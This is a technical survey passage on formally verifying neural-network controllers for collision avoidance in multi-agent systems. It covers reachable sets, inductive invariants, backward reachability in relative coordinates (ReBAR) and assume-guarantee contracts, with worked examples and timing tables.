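| Simple car model | 4 | 50 | OVERTVerify, an older MILP tool, blocks of ten | 16,348 |
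| Simple car model, retrained networks | 4 | 50 | Forward analysis only | 1,158–2,928 |
| Simple car model, retrained networks | 4 | 50 | FABRIC, per property | 260–409 |

Reaching the goal and avoiding a region each need a separate FABRIC run, so the actual saving in computation is a factor of two to three. On an easier problem with 20 steps, the backward part took more computation than it saved, and on an aircraft model with six variables and 10 steps, the results were mixed.

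Running times also depend heavily on the trained weights. On that easier cart problem, OvertPoly took 562 seconds with the original network and 2 seconds with a retrained network of the same architecture. The car-following problem is quick partly because each variable's update depends on only two or three others. When Akinwande and colleagues ignored that structure, the time rose from 12 to 186 seconds. Teams of agents often have such structure, but every system in the table has only one neural controller, and in the car-following problem the car in front follows a fixed braking command.

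### Fixed points

A 50-step guarantee is of limited use for a vehicle that runs all day. One way to remove the time limit is to compute reachable sets until they stop changing. If two successive sets are equal, and the rule for computing the next set does not change with time, all later sets are equal too.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) give an early example in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. One of their two systems is a climb-or-descend adviser like the one described earlier, again with the other aircraft flying level. They divided its states into 653,600 cells, and bounding the networks took 5.54 processor-hours. After the countdown to the loss of horizontal separation ends, the other aircraft may fly alongside at the same speed, so vertical separation has to last indefinitely. The reachable set settled 29 seconds after the countdown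 ended, with the aircraft at least 530 feet apart vertically. A separation of less than 100 feet would have counted as unsafe.

Verifying the second system, which advises turns, took 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours, and the reachable sets stopped changing 115 seconds after the countdown ended. At every step the calculation added back the cells at the edge of the sensing range, since a new aircraft could appear there. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and slightly slower, at 185 feet per second against 200. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with equal speeds. They note that the method cannot succeed in general if the other aircraft has as much control authority, because it could chase the first one into a collision. Two identical agents have equal control authority, so a proof for them has to take the second agent's policy into account.

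The sets may also repeat in a cycle instead of settling. This still gives a proof, because the verifier has checked every set in the cycle. A simpler test keeps the union of all sets so far. The union can only grow, so on a finite grid it must eventually stop growing, provided no run leaves the grid. By then it may include unsafe cells. Coarse cells make this more likely, since a cell that appears to reach itself stays in every later set. In their hill-climbing car example, Julian and Kochenderfer had to split such cells until they no longer appeared to reach themselves, because otherwise the car seemed to get stuck.

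The choice of coordinates also matters. In absolute positions, the two vehicles' reachable sets never stop changing if the leader keeps driving, while the set of possible gaps stays {3} from the start.

### Inductive invariants

When the union stops growing, the system never leaves it. Such a set is an *inductive invariant*, and one can also propose an invariant directly, without computing reachable sets.

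Suppose the follower now corrects its spacing. When the gap is g and the leader moves d, the follower moves d + ½(g − 3), plus a network error e of at most 0.1 in either direction. (It may have to reverse slightly when the leader stands still.) The new gap is 3 + ½(g − 3) − e. Let S be the set of gaps from 2.8 to 3.2. The proof needs four premises:

1. Every allowed starting state is in S. The starting gap is 3.
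2. S contains no forbidden state. A collision is a gap of zero or less.
3. From every state in S, the next state is in S, whatever the leader and the error do within their limits. A deviation of at most 0.2 becomes at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
4. S lies inside the region for which the bounds on the network and the model of the motion hold. If the verifier established the error bound for gaps from 2 to 4, this is true.

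The first state is in S by premise 1, and each state in S is followed by another state in S by premise 3. Every state is therefore in S, and so is safe by premise 2. The proof does not depend on the number of steps.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. If S is "all gaps of at least 2.8" but premise 3 is checked only for gaps up to 4, a policy that lets the gap grow past 4 will reach states where nobody has bounded the network's output, and it might then accelerate into the leader.

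Only one step needs analysis, so wrapping does not arise. Loose bounds still enlarge S, but only by a limited amount. If the verifier can only show that the error is at most ε, S must extend 2ε to either side of 3. The approximate copier has no correction, so its deviation can reach kε, which grows without limit as k increases.

Finding S is the hard part. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) fixes a safe region and trains the policy until every state in the region stays in it after one step. Training took 12.6 seconds for a point mass on a line, with a policy of only three hidden neurons. Later sections cover invariance for pairs of agents, learned functions that describe S, and properties other than avoidance over unlimited time.

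A *controlled* invariant set is weaker, requiring only that some available action keep the state inside. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) constructs such sets so that safety doesn't depend on one particular policy. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest such set from inside and outside. In both papers, the network describes how the system moves. A trained policy can still be unsafe when the state starts in such a set, because the policy may choose a different action, as the follower that always moves 2 units does.

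### Between control steps

All of these proofs use discrete time, so an invariant that holds at every step can fail between steps. For example, if two drones are 2 units apart and each flies towards the other at 2 units per step, they will be 2 units apart again at the next step, having passed through each other.

A safety margin can extend the proof to the moments between checked instants. Every moment lies within half a step of a checked instant, so if the agents approach each other by at most v per step, the distance at any moment is at least the distance at the nearest checked instant minus v/2. The drones approach by 4 units per step, so a proof that they always stay at least 1 unit apart must show at least 3 units at each checked instant. The climb-and-descend proof has enough margin. Its sets describe the aircraft once per second, and climb rates stay within 2,500 feet per minute,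 so the altitude difference changes by at most 21 feet in half a second.

The margin may be too large for agents that move fast or work close together. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* instead uses Taylor models to enclose the motion throughout each step. It adds the action to the state as a variable with zero rate of change, since the controller holds the action constant until the next step.

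## Backward sets in relative coordinates for collision avoidance

A backward calculation starts from the forbidden set and works out which states lead into it. Let F(x, u) be the state that follows x when the agents take the actions u, let π(x) be the actions that the trained policies choose in x, and let C be the set of collisions. Two sets need separate names:

backreachable set = {x : F(x, u) is in C for some allowed u},

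backprojection set = {x : F(x, π(x)) is in C}.

Policies can only choose allowed actions, so the backprojection set lies inside the backreachable set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which gives early versions of both definitions for neural controllers, describes the backreachable set as useful when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet, since the set depends only on the action limits. Verifying a trained policy calls for the backprojection set, because the backreachable set also contains states that the policy handles well. Both sets differ from the region where a collision is unavoidable whatever the agents do, which *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) computes for pairs of agents (see the section on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability).

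Terms vary between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* uses "backward reachable set" for the backprojection set. For systems with disturbances, it also separates states that may reach a target from states that must. A proof of collision avoidance needs every state that may lead to a collision, so it can use an over-approximation, while a proof that an agent reaches a goal needs states that must lead there, so it can only use an under-approximation.

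### Going backward without inverting the network

A ReLU network generally cannot be inverted, because a ReLU output of zero can come from any input of zero or less and many weight matrices have no inverse. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this problem for one agent with linear dynamics by using only forward tools. They first ignore the network and compute a box around the backreachable set by solving two linear programs per state variable. They then bound the network's output over this box with linear functions. Two more linear programs per variable find the lowest and highest values from which some action between those bounds leads into the target. The resulting box contains the backprojection set and becomes the target for the previous time step.

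Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moves in the plane around a square obstacle. The network has two hidden layers of 10 neurons and imitates a vector field that splits in front of the obstacle. The starting set lies across the dividing line. Forward boxes over nine steps took 0.5 seconds to compute and overlapped the obstacle. Backward boxes took 2.35 seconds and did not touch the starting set, which proves safety for those nine steps. The split that makes convex forward sets fail matters less here, because a backward set only has to contain states that lead into the obstacle. When they deliberately trained a policy to drive into the obstacle along one diagonal, the backward boxes for five and six steps overlapped the starting set, so the method correctly did not certify the policy.

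Slack accumulates in backward analysis as it does in forward analysis. On a test system with two state variables, the last box exceeded the smallest box around the true set by 22 times the smaller box's area. A refined version, which requires each state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to the target, reduced the excess to 2.7 times that area but took 2.5 times as long.

### When the obstacle is another agent

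These methods need a fixed target, but other agents move, so the calculation is uninformative in absolute positions. In the two-vehicle example, with follower position f and leader position l, the collisions are all points (f, l) with l ≤ f. Every f has a colliding l and every l has a colliding f, so the smallest box containing the collisions is the whole plane. This box includes the actual start, (0, 3), so it cannot rule out a collision from there.

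Let g = l − f be the gap, so the collision set is g ≤ 0. If both vehicles could choose any displacement between 0 and 2, the gap could shrink by up to 2 in one step, so the backreachable set is g ≤ 2. A second step back gives g ≤ 4, which contains the starting gap of 3. Under the actual policies, the follower moves as far as the leader, so the gap does not change and the backprojection set is g ≤ 0. The vehicles can therefore collide at the next step only if they are already in a collision. One backward step proves safety for all time, whereas the separate forward boxes failed at the second step.

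By contrast, the follower that always moves 2 units has the backprojection set g ≤ 2 and the two-step set g ≤ 4, because its leader may stop. The starting gap of 3 is in the two-step set, and that run does collide at step 2.

Relative coordinates were already in use for pairs of aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system in which 45 networks, each with 6 layers of 50 neurons, choose among five turn commands. The commands depend only on relative position and heading, so Bak and Tran could place the other aircraft at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. For a fixed command, the motion is linear and reversible, which makes each backward step exact. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so they only had to run the networks at finitely many points.

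The search usually found collisions in the original, unrounded system in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already leaving the other's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million runs produced 17 collisions on average, and when the altitude difference changed, they produced 0.07. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. In their model, however, the other aircraft always flies straight, so only one of the two makes decisions.

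### One optimisation problem per facet

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* introduces ReBAR (Relative Backward Reachability) for two agents with linear dynamics, each controlled by a ReLU network that takes the measured joint state as input. Let p be the position of agent 2 minus the position of agent 1. In the experiments, the collision set C is the box of all p with both coordinates between −1 and 1, which contains every relative position where two discs of radius 0.5 touch.

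The verifier chooses a direction a in the plane and solves a MILP:

minimise aᵀp, subject to: the joint state lies in a region X; both agents act according to their networks; the next relative position lies in C.

If the minimum of aᵀp is b, every relative position p in the backprojection set satisfies aᵀp ≥ b. Each such inequality gives one facet, and the facets for several directions enclose the set in a polygon. For instance, a = (1, 0) gives the leftmost position of agent 2, relative to agent 1, from which the two policies lead to a collision at the next step. The MILP represents the networks exactly, so the polygon is the tightest one with those directions, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

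Although the polygon is two-dimensional, the MILP still has to search over the full joint state because the networks take absolute positions as input. Relative coordinates remove the need to specify where and when a collision happens, so one calculation covers every place in X and every time step. The verifier can complete it before the agents start to move.

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett call a pair *verified safe* if it never collides after any start outside C. A pair passes their test if the polygon P̄ lies inside C, and the proof that this guarantees safety is by induction. Any position outside C is also outside P̄. Since P̄ contains every position that leads into C at the next step, the next position is also outside C. "No collision" is therefore an inductive invariant of the kind described in the previous section.

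If a includes the directions of all four sides of C, P̄ fits inside C exactly when the backprojection set does, because each bound is the true extreme in its direction. Extra facets describe the dangerous positions more closely but cannot change the test's result. When the test fails, the solver has found a joint state outside C from which the two policies collide in one step, for some measurement error within the stated limits. This can still be a false alarm, because the agents may never reach that state in a real run.

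### More steps, and positions known only roughly

A pair of policies that fails the test may still be safe from most relative positions. The verifier can take P̄ as the new target and repeat the calculation to find the positions that may lead to a collision in two steps, then three, and so on. If the current relative position lies outside the first k polygons, the agents cannot collide within k steps. Each repetition takes about as long as the first, and the overestimate can grow because each starts from a polygon that already contains extra positions.

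As with forward sets, repeating the computation can give a guarantee with no time limit. If a new polygon lies inside the union of C and the earlier polygons, a pair of agents that starts outside the union stays outside. ReBAR's published procedure stops after a chosen number of steps and does not include this check.

During operation, the agents may know their positions only to within a range. Dong and colleagues describe the possible relative positions by linear inequalities and solve a linear program to check whether any of them lies in P̄. If the program has no solution, no collision can occur at the next step. Solving it takes about a millisecond because it contains no networks.

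Two of their cases show what the policies contribute. In both, the agents may be as little as 1.5 units apart horizontally and each can move up to 1 unit per step along each axis, so action limits alone cannot rule out a collision. In the first, agent 1 is on the left and its goal is to the right, beyond agent 2, and the check correctly raises an alarm. In the second, agent 2 is on the left, so agent 1 moves away from it toward the goal, and the check clears the pair.

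An alarm warns the agents that they may collide at the next step under their trained policies, but it does not supply a different action. One step of warning can also be too short for vehicles that need several steps to stop. Polygons computed for several steps give earlier warnings but cause more false alarms.

### From one pair to a team

ReBAR-MA applies the same calculation to all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a team of n agents. If every polygon lies inside its collision set, no two agents ever collide, by the same induction applied to all pairs at once.

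If every pair is safe, the whole team is safe, because the policies are fixed. Each agent takes one action, and the tests for all its pairs examine that same action. With a freely chosen controller, an action that avoids one neighbour may cause a collision with another, so safe choices for each pair need not combine into a safe choice for the team. The section on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability discusses this problem.

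Agent 1 may still swerve to avoid agent 3 and hit agent 2. The test covers this case because both networks take the whole joint state as input and the position of agent 3 is a free variable in the MILP for agents 1 and 2. The solver can choose the worst-case position for agent 3, even one where it already overlaps agent 1. The result is therefore sound but can be conservative, more so as the team grows.

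A verifier could soundly exclude these overlaps, because the induction has already established that no pair has collided so far, but Dong and colleagues do not do this. The condition "agent 3 is outside the box around agent 1" is not convex, so it would add binary variables to the MILP, for example one for each side of the box. The proofs would also depend on one another, because the tighter version would hold only if all the pairs passed verification. The current proof for agents 1 and 2 holds even if agents 3 and 4 collide.

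### What the experiments measured

In the main experiment, two agents cross a 10 × 10 area towards goals at (9, 5) and (5, 9). Their networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a geometric rule under which both agents adjust their velocities to avoid each other. The networks were trained on a million examples to a mean squared error of 0.001. Dong and colleagues allowed measurement errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. Computing the polygon offline took 11.2 seconds, and the online check took 1.4 milliseconds on average. For agents whose networks choose accelerations instead of velocities, the offline computation took 9.7 seconds.

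The pair did not pass the test because the polygon extends beyond C, mainly at positions with agent 2 to the lower right of agent 1, where the agents' routes to their goals cross. All the dangerous positions found in 2 million simulations lie inside the polygon, as soundness requires. The polygon also contains positions where sampling found no collision. Some of these may be dangerous positions that sampling missed, and others are included only because a convex shape must fill the space between dangerous positions. The low training error evidently did not guarantee safety, though a measurement error half as large as the safety distance may account for some of the failures.

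In the experiment with larger teams, the networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The times per pair in this table come from that experiment. Each total is the time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs, which assumes that one computer solves the pairs in sequence.

| Agents | Pairs | Offline time per pair (s) | Total in sequence | Online check per pair (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 | 3.4 minutes | 1.5 |
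| 4 | 6 | 218 | 22 minutes | 1.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 265 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 251 | 2.0 hours | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 322 | 4.0 hours | 1.6 |

The time per pair rises by only 60% from 2 agents to 10, because each MILP contains two networks, with 80 hidden neurons in total, regardless of team size. A stacked problem for ten agents would contain 400 hidden neurons. With 45 processors, the ten-agent calculation would take minutes, since the pairs can be computed independently. Running the online checks for all 45 pairs in sequence takes about 0.07 seconds.

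These timings are not evidence that the team is safe. The ten agents were trained to imitate a vector field that Rober and colleagues designed for steering around a fixed obstacle, not to avoid one another. The polygons therefore mark dangerous regions, and simulated collisions fall inside them. The only system in the paper that passes the unlimited-time test is the fork described earlier, in which one agent moves and the other stays at the origin. So the paper demonstrates a sound method and reports its running times on ten neural agents, but it does not prove that two moving neural agents never collide.

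### Premises of the proof

The induction assumes that the joint state is in X at every step, but the test does not ensure this. An agent at the edge of the 10 × 10 area can leave it in a single step, after which the MILP's result no longer applies. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) states the same premise for single agents, with the user supplying a region that contains all possible previous states. Backward methods need such a region because a target does not limit where runs may come from. An aircraft at an unrealistically high speed could reach the target from very far away. One could check the premise for a team with further MILPs that maximise and minimise each coordinate of the next state over X, to confirm that the state stays in X.

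Momentum is a harder problem because the test requires that no state in X outside C leads into C, however fast the agents are moving. The accelerating agents can each change their velocity by up to 2 units per step. If they are 1.5 units apart and approaching at 3 units per step, they will be 0.5 units apart one step later even if both brake as hard as they can. When X includes such speeds, every policy fails the test. Repeating the calculation does not help much, because the polygons record only positions. Each new target includes every position from which some speed is dangerous, and the next step combines those positions with all speeds again.

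The test also checks positions only at the control steps. Relative positions can shift by up to 2 units per step along each axis, which is the full width of the collision box, so an agent can cross a corner of the box between steps. Seen from agent 1, agent 2 might be at (1.1, 0) at one step and (0, 1.1) at the next. Both positions are outside the box, but halfway along a straight path the agents' centres are only 0.78 apart, and discs of radius 0.5 overlap at that distance. By the margin argument of the previous section, testing with a box that extends 2 units in each direction would rule out such collisions but would make the test much harder to pass.

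Finally, the dynamics are linear and the networks are piecewise linear. Dong and colleagues leave other activation functions, other dynamics, and policies that see only part of the joint state to future work.

### Later backward methods

Single-agent research has since loosened several of these restrictions. Rober, Katz and colleagues enclosed nonlinear dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds, which a MILP can handle, and certified a system with six state variables. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) tightens the sets by splitting them, and gives the example of a ground vehicle that must avoid two obstacles. Domain refinement instead uses each computed set as the region X for the next computation. The smaller region gives tighter bounds on the network and therefore a smaller set, and the process repeats until the improvement is negligible.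 *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* extends domain refinement from linear to nonlinear dynamics.

Backward sets remain difficult to compute. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that no scalable algorithm computes them directly, and therefore approximates them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses backward analysis alongside falsification and forward analysis to verify controllers that act on images. *BernBRS* (2026) computes certified backward sets for networks whose neurons apply Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) adds a training penalty on the volume of the computed forward sets. In a test with a simulated vehicle, the penalty made these sets much tighter, while the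 true reachable sets and the vehicle's performance stayed almost the same.

All these methods analyse a single closed loop. To apply one of them to two agents, a verifier would have to merge the agents' networks and make the relative position a state variable, since boxes in absolute positions have the same problem as in the two-vehicle example. Nobody seems to have published this or a direct successor to ReBAR for teams of neural agents. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) instead verifies decision trees distilled from the policies. A proof about the trees applies to the original networks only where the trees and networks choose the same actions.

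## Assume-guarantee contracts between agents

When a verifier bounds one agent at a time, each agent's bound holds only if its neighbours stay within theirs. An *assume-guarantee contract* makes this dependence explicit by pairing an assumption about what an agent receives from the others with a guarantee about what the agent does as long as the assumption holds. If every agent meets its contract and the contracts fit together, the team is safe, and the verifier does not have to analyse all the policies in a single calculation.

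### Contracts and how they combine

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) treat an agent as a system that turns an input signal d into an output signal y, where a signal lists one value for every time step. A contract is a pair (D, Ω), where D is the set of input signals the agent may expect and Ω is the set of permitted pairs (d, y). The agent *satisfies* the contract if, for every d in D and every output y it can produce from d, the pair (d, y) is in Ω. The contract does not restrict the agent's outputs for inputs outside D.

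In the two-vehicle example, the leader's contract has no assumption and guarantees a displacement between 0 and 2 at every step. The follower's contract assumes that the leader's displacement is in that range and guarantees that the follower moves exactly as far as the leader. Both vehicles satisfy their contracts, and the two guarantees together keep the gap at 3 for all time. If the follower guaranteed only a displacement between 0 and 2, its contract would still hold but would not rule out a collision, because a follower that always moves 2 units also satisfies it and hits a stopped leader. The stronger guarantee can be expressed because Ω contains pairs, which can relate an agent's output to its input, while separate boxes cannot.

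A contract (D₁, Ω₁) *refines* (D₂, Ω₂) if D₁ contains D₂ and, for inputs in D₂, every pair in Ω₁ is also in Ω₂. Its assumption is then no stronger and its guarantee on D₂ no weaker, so any agent that satisfies (D₁, Ω₁) also satisfies (D₂, Ω₂). For example, a contract that requires the follower to copy displacements between 0 and 3 refines one that requires this only between 0 and 2.

*Composition* produces one contract for a chain of agents in which each agent's output is the next agent's input. The composite assumption contains each input d in D₁ for which every output that Ω₁ permits lies in D₂. The composite guarantee contains (d, y₂) if there is an intermediate signal y₁ with (d, y₁) in Ω₁ and (y₁, y₂) in Ω₂. Sharf and colleagues prove that a chain satisfies the composite contract if each agent satisfies its own.

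This theorem can hold vacuously. If the follower's contract covered only displacements up to 1 while the leader may move 2, no input would meet the composite assumption. Every system satisfies a contract whose assumption is impossible, so a verifier also has to check that the assumption can hold.

Bertrand Meyer developed contracts in software engineering from the mid-1980s for designing programs from separate modules. Computer scientists then developed rules for checking finite-state systems piece by piece. More recently, control theorists have adapted contracts to systems with continuous states, such as vehicles, whose inputs and outputs are physical quantities that change over time.

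### Circular promises and their repair

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe the simplest proof rule for a system with two components, M₁ and M₂. It has two premises:

1. M₁ satisfies the property P whenever the assumption A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A without any assumption of its own.

The combined system then satisfies P. The paper's formula for M₂ has P where the argument requires A. The leader and follower fit this rule because the leader's behavior does not depend on the follower.

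When two robots react to each other, neither can guarantee anything unconditionally, and using each robot's guarantee as the other's assumption can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose robot 1 guarantees that it will stay still forever if robot 2 does, and robot 2 guarantees the same about robot 1. These contracts do not imply that both robots stay still. If both move at the same instant, each robot's assumption is false, so neither violates its contract. Similarly, in logic, "p implies q" and "q implies p" are both true when p and q are both false.

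Extending each guarantee one step beyond its assumption fixes the problem. Robot 1's contract now guarantees, for every k, that if robot 2 has been stationary through step k, robot 1 will be stationary through step k+1. Robot 2's contract gives the same guarantee with the roles reversed, and both robots are stationary at step 0. If either robot moved, there would be a first step m at which one did. Both would have been stationary through step m−1, so the contracts would require both to be stationary at step m, which is a contradiction.

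Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, turn this argument into a general theorem. For agents that each promise to stay in a set Sᵢ, it has four premises:

1. Every agent starts in its set.
2. Outside disturbances stay within stated limits.
3. If agent i is in Sᵢ at step k and its neighbours' outputs lie within the bounds it assumes, then agent i is in Sᵢ at step k+1.
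4. Whenever an agent is in its set, its output lies within the bounds that its neighbours assume.

By induction, all agents stay in their sets forever. (In the paper, the general form of the matching condition has the implication reversed, but the proof uses the direction given here.) Only the third premise involves an agent's dynamics and policy, and it covers one agent at a time.

The closed loops considered so far already have the one-step delay, because each policy reads the state at step k and its action changes the state at step k+1. The delay disappears if agents react to one another's actions within the same step. For example, if two robots each copy the other's current displacement, their displacements must be equal, but their policies don't determine how far they move.

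Continuous time has no next step, so the guarantee has to hold for a short time beyond its assumption. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish two notions of satisfaction. Under *weak satisfaction*, if the assumption has held up to time t, so has the guarantee. This is enough when the physical influence between agents runs in one direction, because the proof can start with an agent that no other agent influences and work down the chain. It is not enough when the influence forms a cycle. Suppose both robots are still up to time 1 and moving at every later time. Neither violates its weak contract, because both were still up to time 1, and at any time t > 1 each robot's assumption about the other is already false.

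*Uniform strong satisfaction* requires the guarantee to hold until t + δ, with the same δ > 0 for every t. Under this definition, the robots break their contracts, because both were still up to time 1 and so had to stay still until 1 + δ.

If δ could depend on t, the extensions might shrink so quickly that they never pass a certain time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. This matters for promises such as "the distance is greater than 1", where the boundary value is itself a violation. The distance could fall to exactly 1 at time 1, even though at every earlier time the promise held for slightly longer. If a distance of exactly 1 were allowed, continuity would carry the guarantee to time 1 and the proof could resume from there. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas use the uniform version because their tasks lead to promises that exclude the boundary value. Their controllers are explicit formulas,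 not neural networks.

### Reachable boxes as promises

The per-agent reachable sets of Gates and colleagues are contracts of this kind. Let Rᵢ(k) be agent i's box at step k. Agent i assumes that each neighbour j is in Rⱼ(k), and guarantees that it will be in Rᵢ(k+1). The SDP that bounds the agent's next state proves this guarantee, which matches the neighbours' assumptions because they assume the box that the calculation produced. The argument therefore also covers agents that influence one another in both directions, as neighbouring areas of the power grid do.

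If vehicle 3 of a platoon gets a new policy, the verifier only has to check that vehicle 3 still stays within its old boxes. The other vehicles' proofs still hold because those boxes are all they assumed about vehicle 3. With a stacked computation, the verifier would have to start again from the beginning.

The cost is that a loose promise can make a neighbour's proof fail. Suppose two robots hold their positions 0.45 units apart on a line, and each disturbs the other. If one robot stays within b of its position, the other can stay within 0.1 + ½b of its own. Promises b₁ and b₂ fit together if

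b₁ ≥ 0.1 + ½b₂ and b₂ ≥ 0.1 + ½b₁.

The smallest solution is b₁ = b₂ = 0.2, which proves that the robots never touch, since 0.2 + 0.2 < 0.45. Suppose the bound on robot 2's network is loose, so the verifier can only show that robot 2 stays within 0.3. Robot 1's bound then becomes 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, so its guarantee of 0.2 cannot be proved, even if robot 2 never actually strays further than 0.2.

Robots can tighten promises that are loose but consistent. If both start with a promise of 0.3, each can prove 0.25 from the other's promise, then 0.225, then 0.2125. After the third round the sum is 0.425 and the proof succeeds. Chen and colleagues prove that this iteration converges if the initial promises are consistent and a larger assumed bound never yields a smaller guaranteed one.

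Sometimes no promises can satisfy both robots' conditions. For example, if each robot passed on the other's full deviation, the conditions would be b₁ ≥ 0.1 + b₂ and b₂ ≥ 0.1 + b₁, which contradict each other. For two agents with linear bounds like these, a solution exists exactly when the product of the two coupling factors is below 1. Control engineers call this the small-gain condition.

### Writing, searching for and computing contracts

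Engineers can write a contract by hand when they know what each agent should guarantee. Sharf and colleagues write one for two cars on a single-lane road. The follower must keep the margin p₂ − p₁ − hv₁ at zero or above, where p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the follower and leader, v₁ is the follower's speed and h = 2 seconds. The contract assumes that the leader obeys the laws of motion and accelerates or brakes at no more than 9.8 m/s². The follower uses an explicit control law, not a neural network. Two linear programs, the larger with 12 variables, prove that the follower satisfies the contract for all time. One shows that the margin is not negative at the start, and the other shows that if it is not negative at one step, it is at least 0.2 metres at the next.

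Substituting the control law into the equations of motion shows that the new margin is always exactly 0.2 metres, whatever the leader does, so the proof does not use the limit on the leader's acceleration. This result depends on the follower's acceleration being unlimited. If both cars drive at 30 m/s and are 160 metres apart, the control law requires an acceleration of 499 m/s², about 50 times that of gravity. With realistic engine and brake limits, the follower could not always correct an error in one step, and the proof would need the assumption about the leader's braking. If the follower used a neural network, the constraints for that network would also turn the linear programs into MILPs.

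A computer can also search for contracts if their guarantees have adjustable parameters, such as the one parameter per agent in the two-robot example. Chen and colleagues apply this approach to a power-grid model with three generator and six load connection points. For each point, they choose many possible bounds on its neighbours and compute the bound that the point can then guarantee. A mixed-integer program picks a combination in which every point's guarantee satisfies its neighbours' assumptions. They report no run time, but the computation grows linearly with network size when the network is sparsely connected.

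In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) consider subsystems with linear dynamics, each of which promises to keep its states and actions within zonotopes with adjustable segment lengths. Each subsystem treats its neighbours' promised sets, scaled by the strength of the coupling, as a disturbance it must withstand. For given lengths, solving a linear program gives the subsystem's controller and the amount by which its states and actions would exceed its promised sets. The contracts are compatible if these excesses sum to zero. The sum is a convex function of the lengths, so a descent search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

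The benchmark consists of subsystems with two state variables each, scattered over a square and coupled when they are close together. The table compares the search with two methods that each solve a single large program, one for a central controller and the other for separate controllers.

| Subsystems | Coupling parameter | Central controller (s) | Separate controllers, one program (s) | Search, one subsystem at a time (s) |
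|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1,047 | 192 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.1 | timed out | 961 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 0.01 | timed out | timed out | 27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | timed out | 217 |

The search times exclude the time needed to set up the programs. More important, Ghasemi and colleagues had to weaken the coupling as the number of subsystems grew, because otherwise contracts might not exist. With 10,000 subsystems in the same square, each has about 200 times as many neighbours as with 50, but each neighbour's influence is 10,000 times weaker, so the total influence on a subsystem is about 50 times smaller. The benchmark shows that the search is fast for large, weakly coupled systems, but gives little information about robots that react strongly to one another. The convexity also depends on linear dynamics and on the freedom to choose the controllers, and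 neither is available when verifying trained ReLU policies.

New contracts can be computed from existing ones written as logical formulas. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) shows how to do this for formulas that combine initial conditions, conditions that hold at every step, and conditions that hold infinitely often. The paper covers compositions and *quotients*. A quotient is the least demanding contract for a missing component that ensures the whole system meets its target when that component is combined with the existing ones.

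Their emergency-braking example has a vehicle that follows a commanded speed u to within 0.5 m/s. The target requires the speed at the next step to be at most d − 1, where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. The missing supervisor, which issues the commands, can meet this by keeping u ≤ d − 1.5, a requirement that does not involve the vehicle's actual speed. Eliminating such variables is the hard part of the calculation, and the exact result may not be expressible in the same class of formulas, so the algorithm returns a sound approximation. In one family of Boolean test formulas, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than 600 seconds. For formulas with real-valued variables, eliminating up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. None of the components is a neural network, but a quotient could serve as the specification for one.

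### Contracts for trained policies

A verifier can check whether a trained network satisfies its contract. Training can also encourage the network to satisfy the contract, without proving that it does.

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed deriving contracts from a network's training data and then checking them, because it is hard to write down what a network should do for every input. They group nearby inputs with the same correct output into clusters. The candidate contract for each cluster is that every input within a certain distance of its centre produces that output. The verifier Reluplex then proves or refutes the contract. They applied this method to networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Bak and Tran also studied, using about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories. Reluplex proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the correct advisory,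 and in the other 52 it never gives a particular wrong one.

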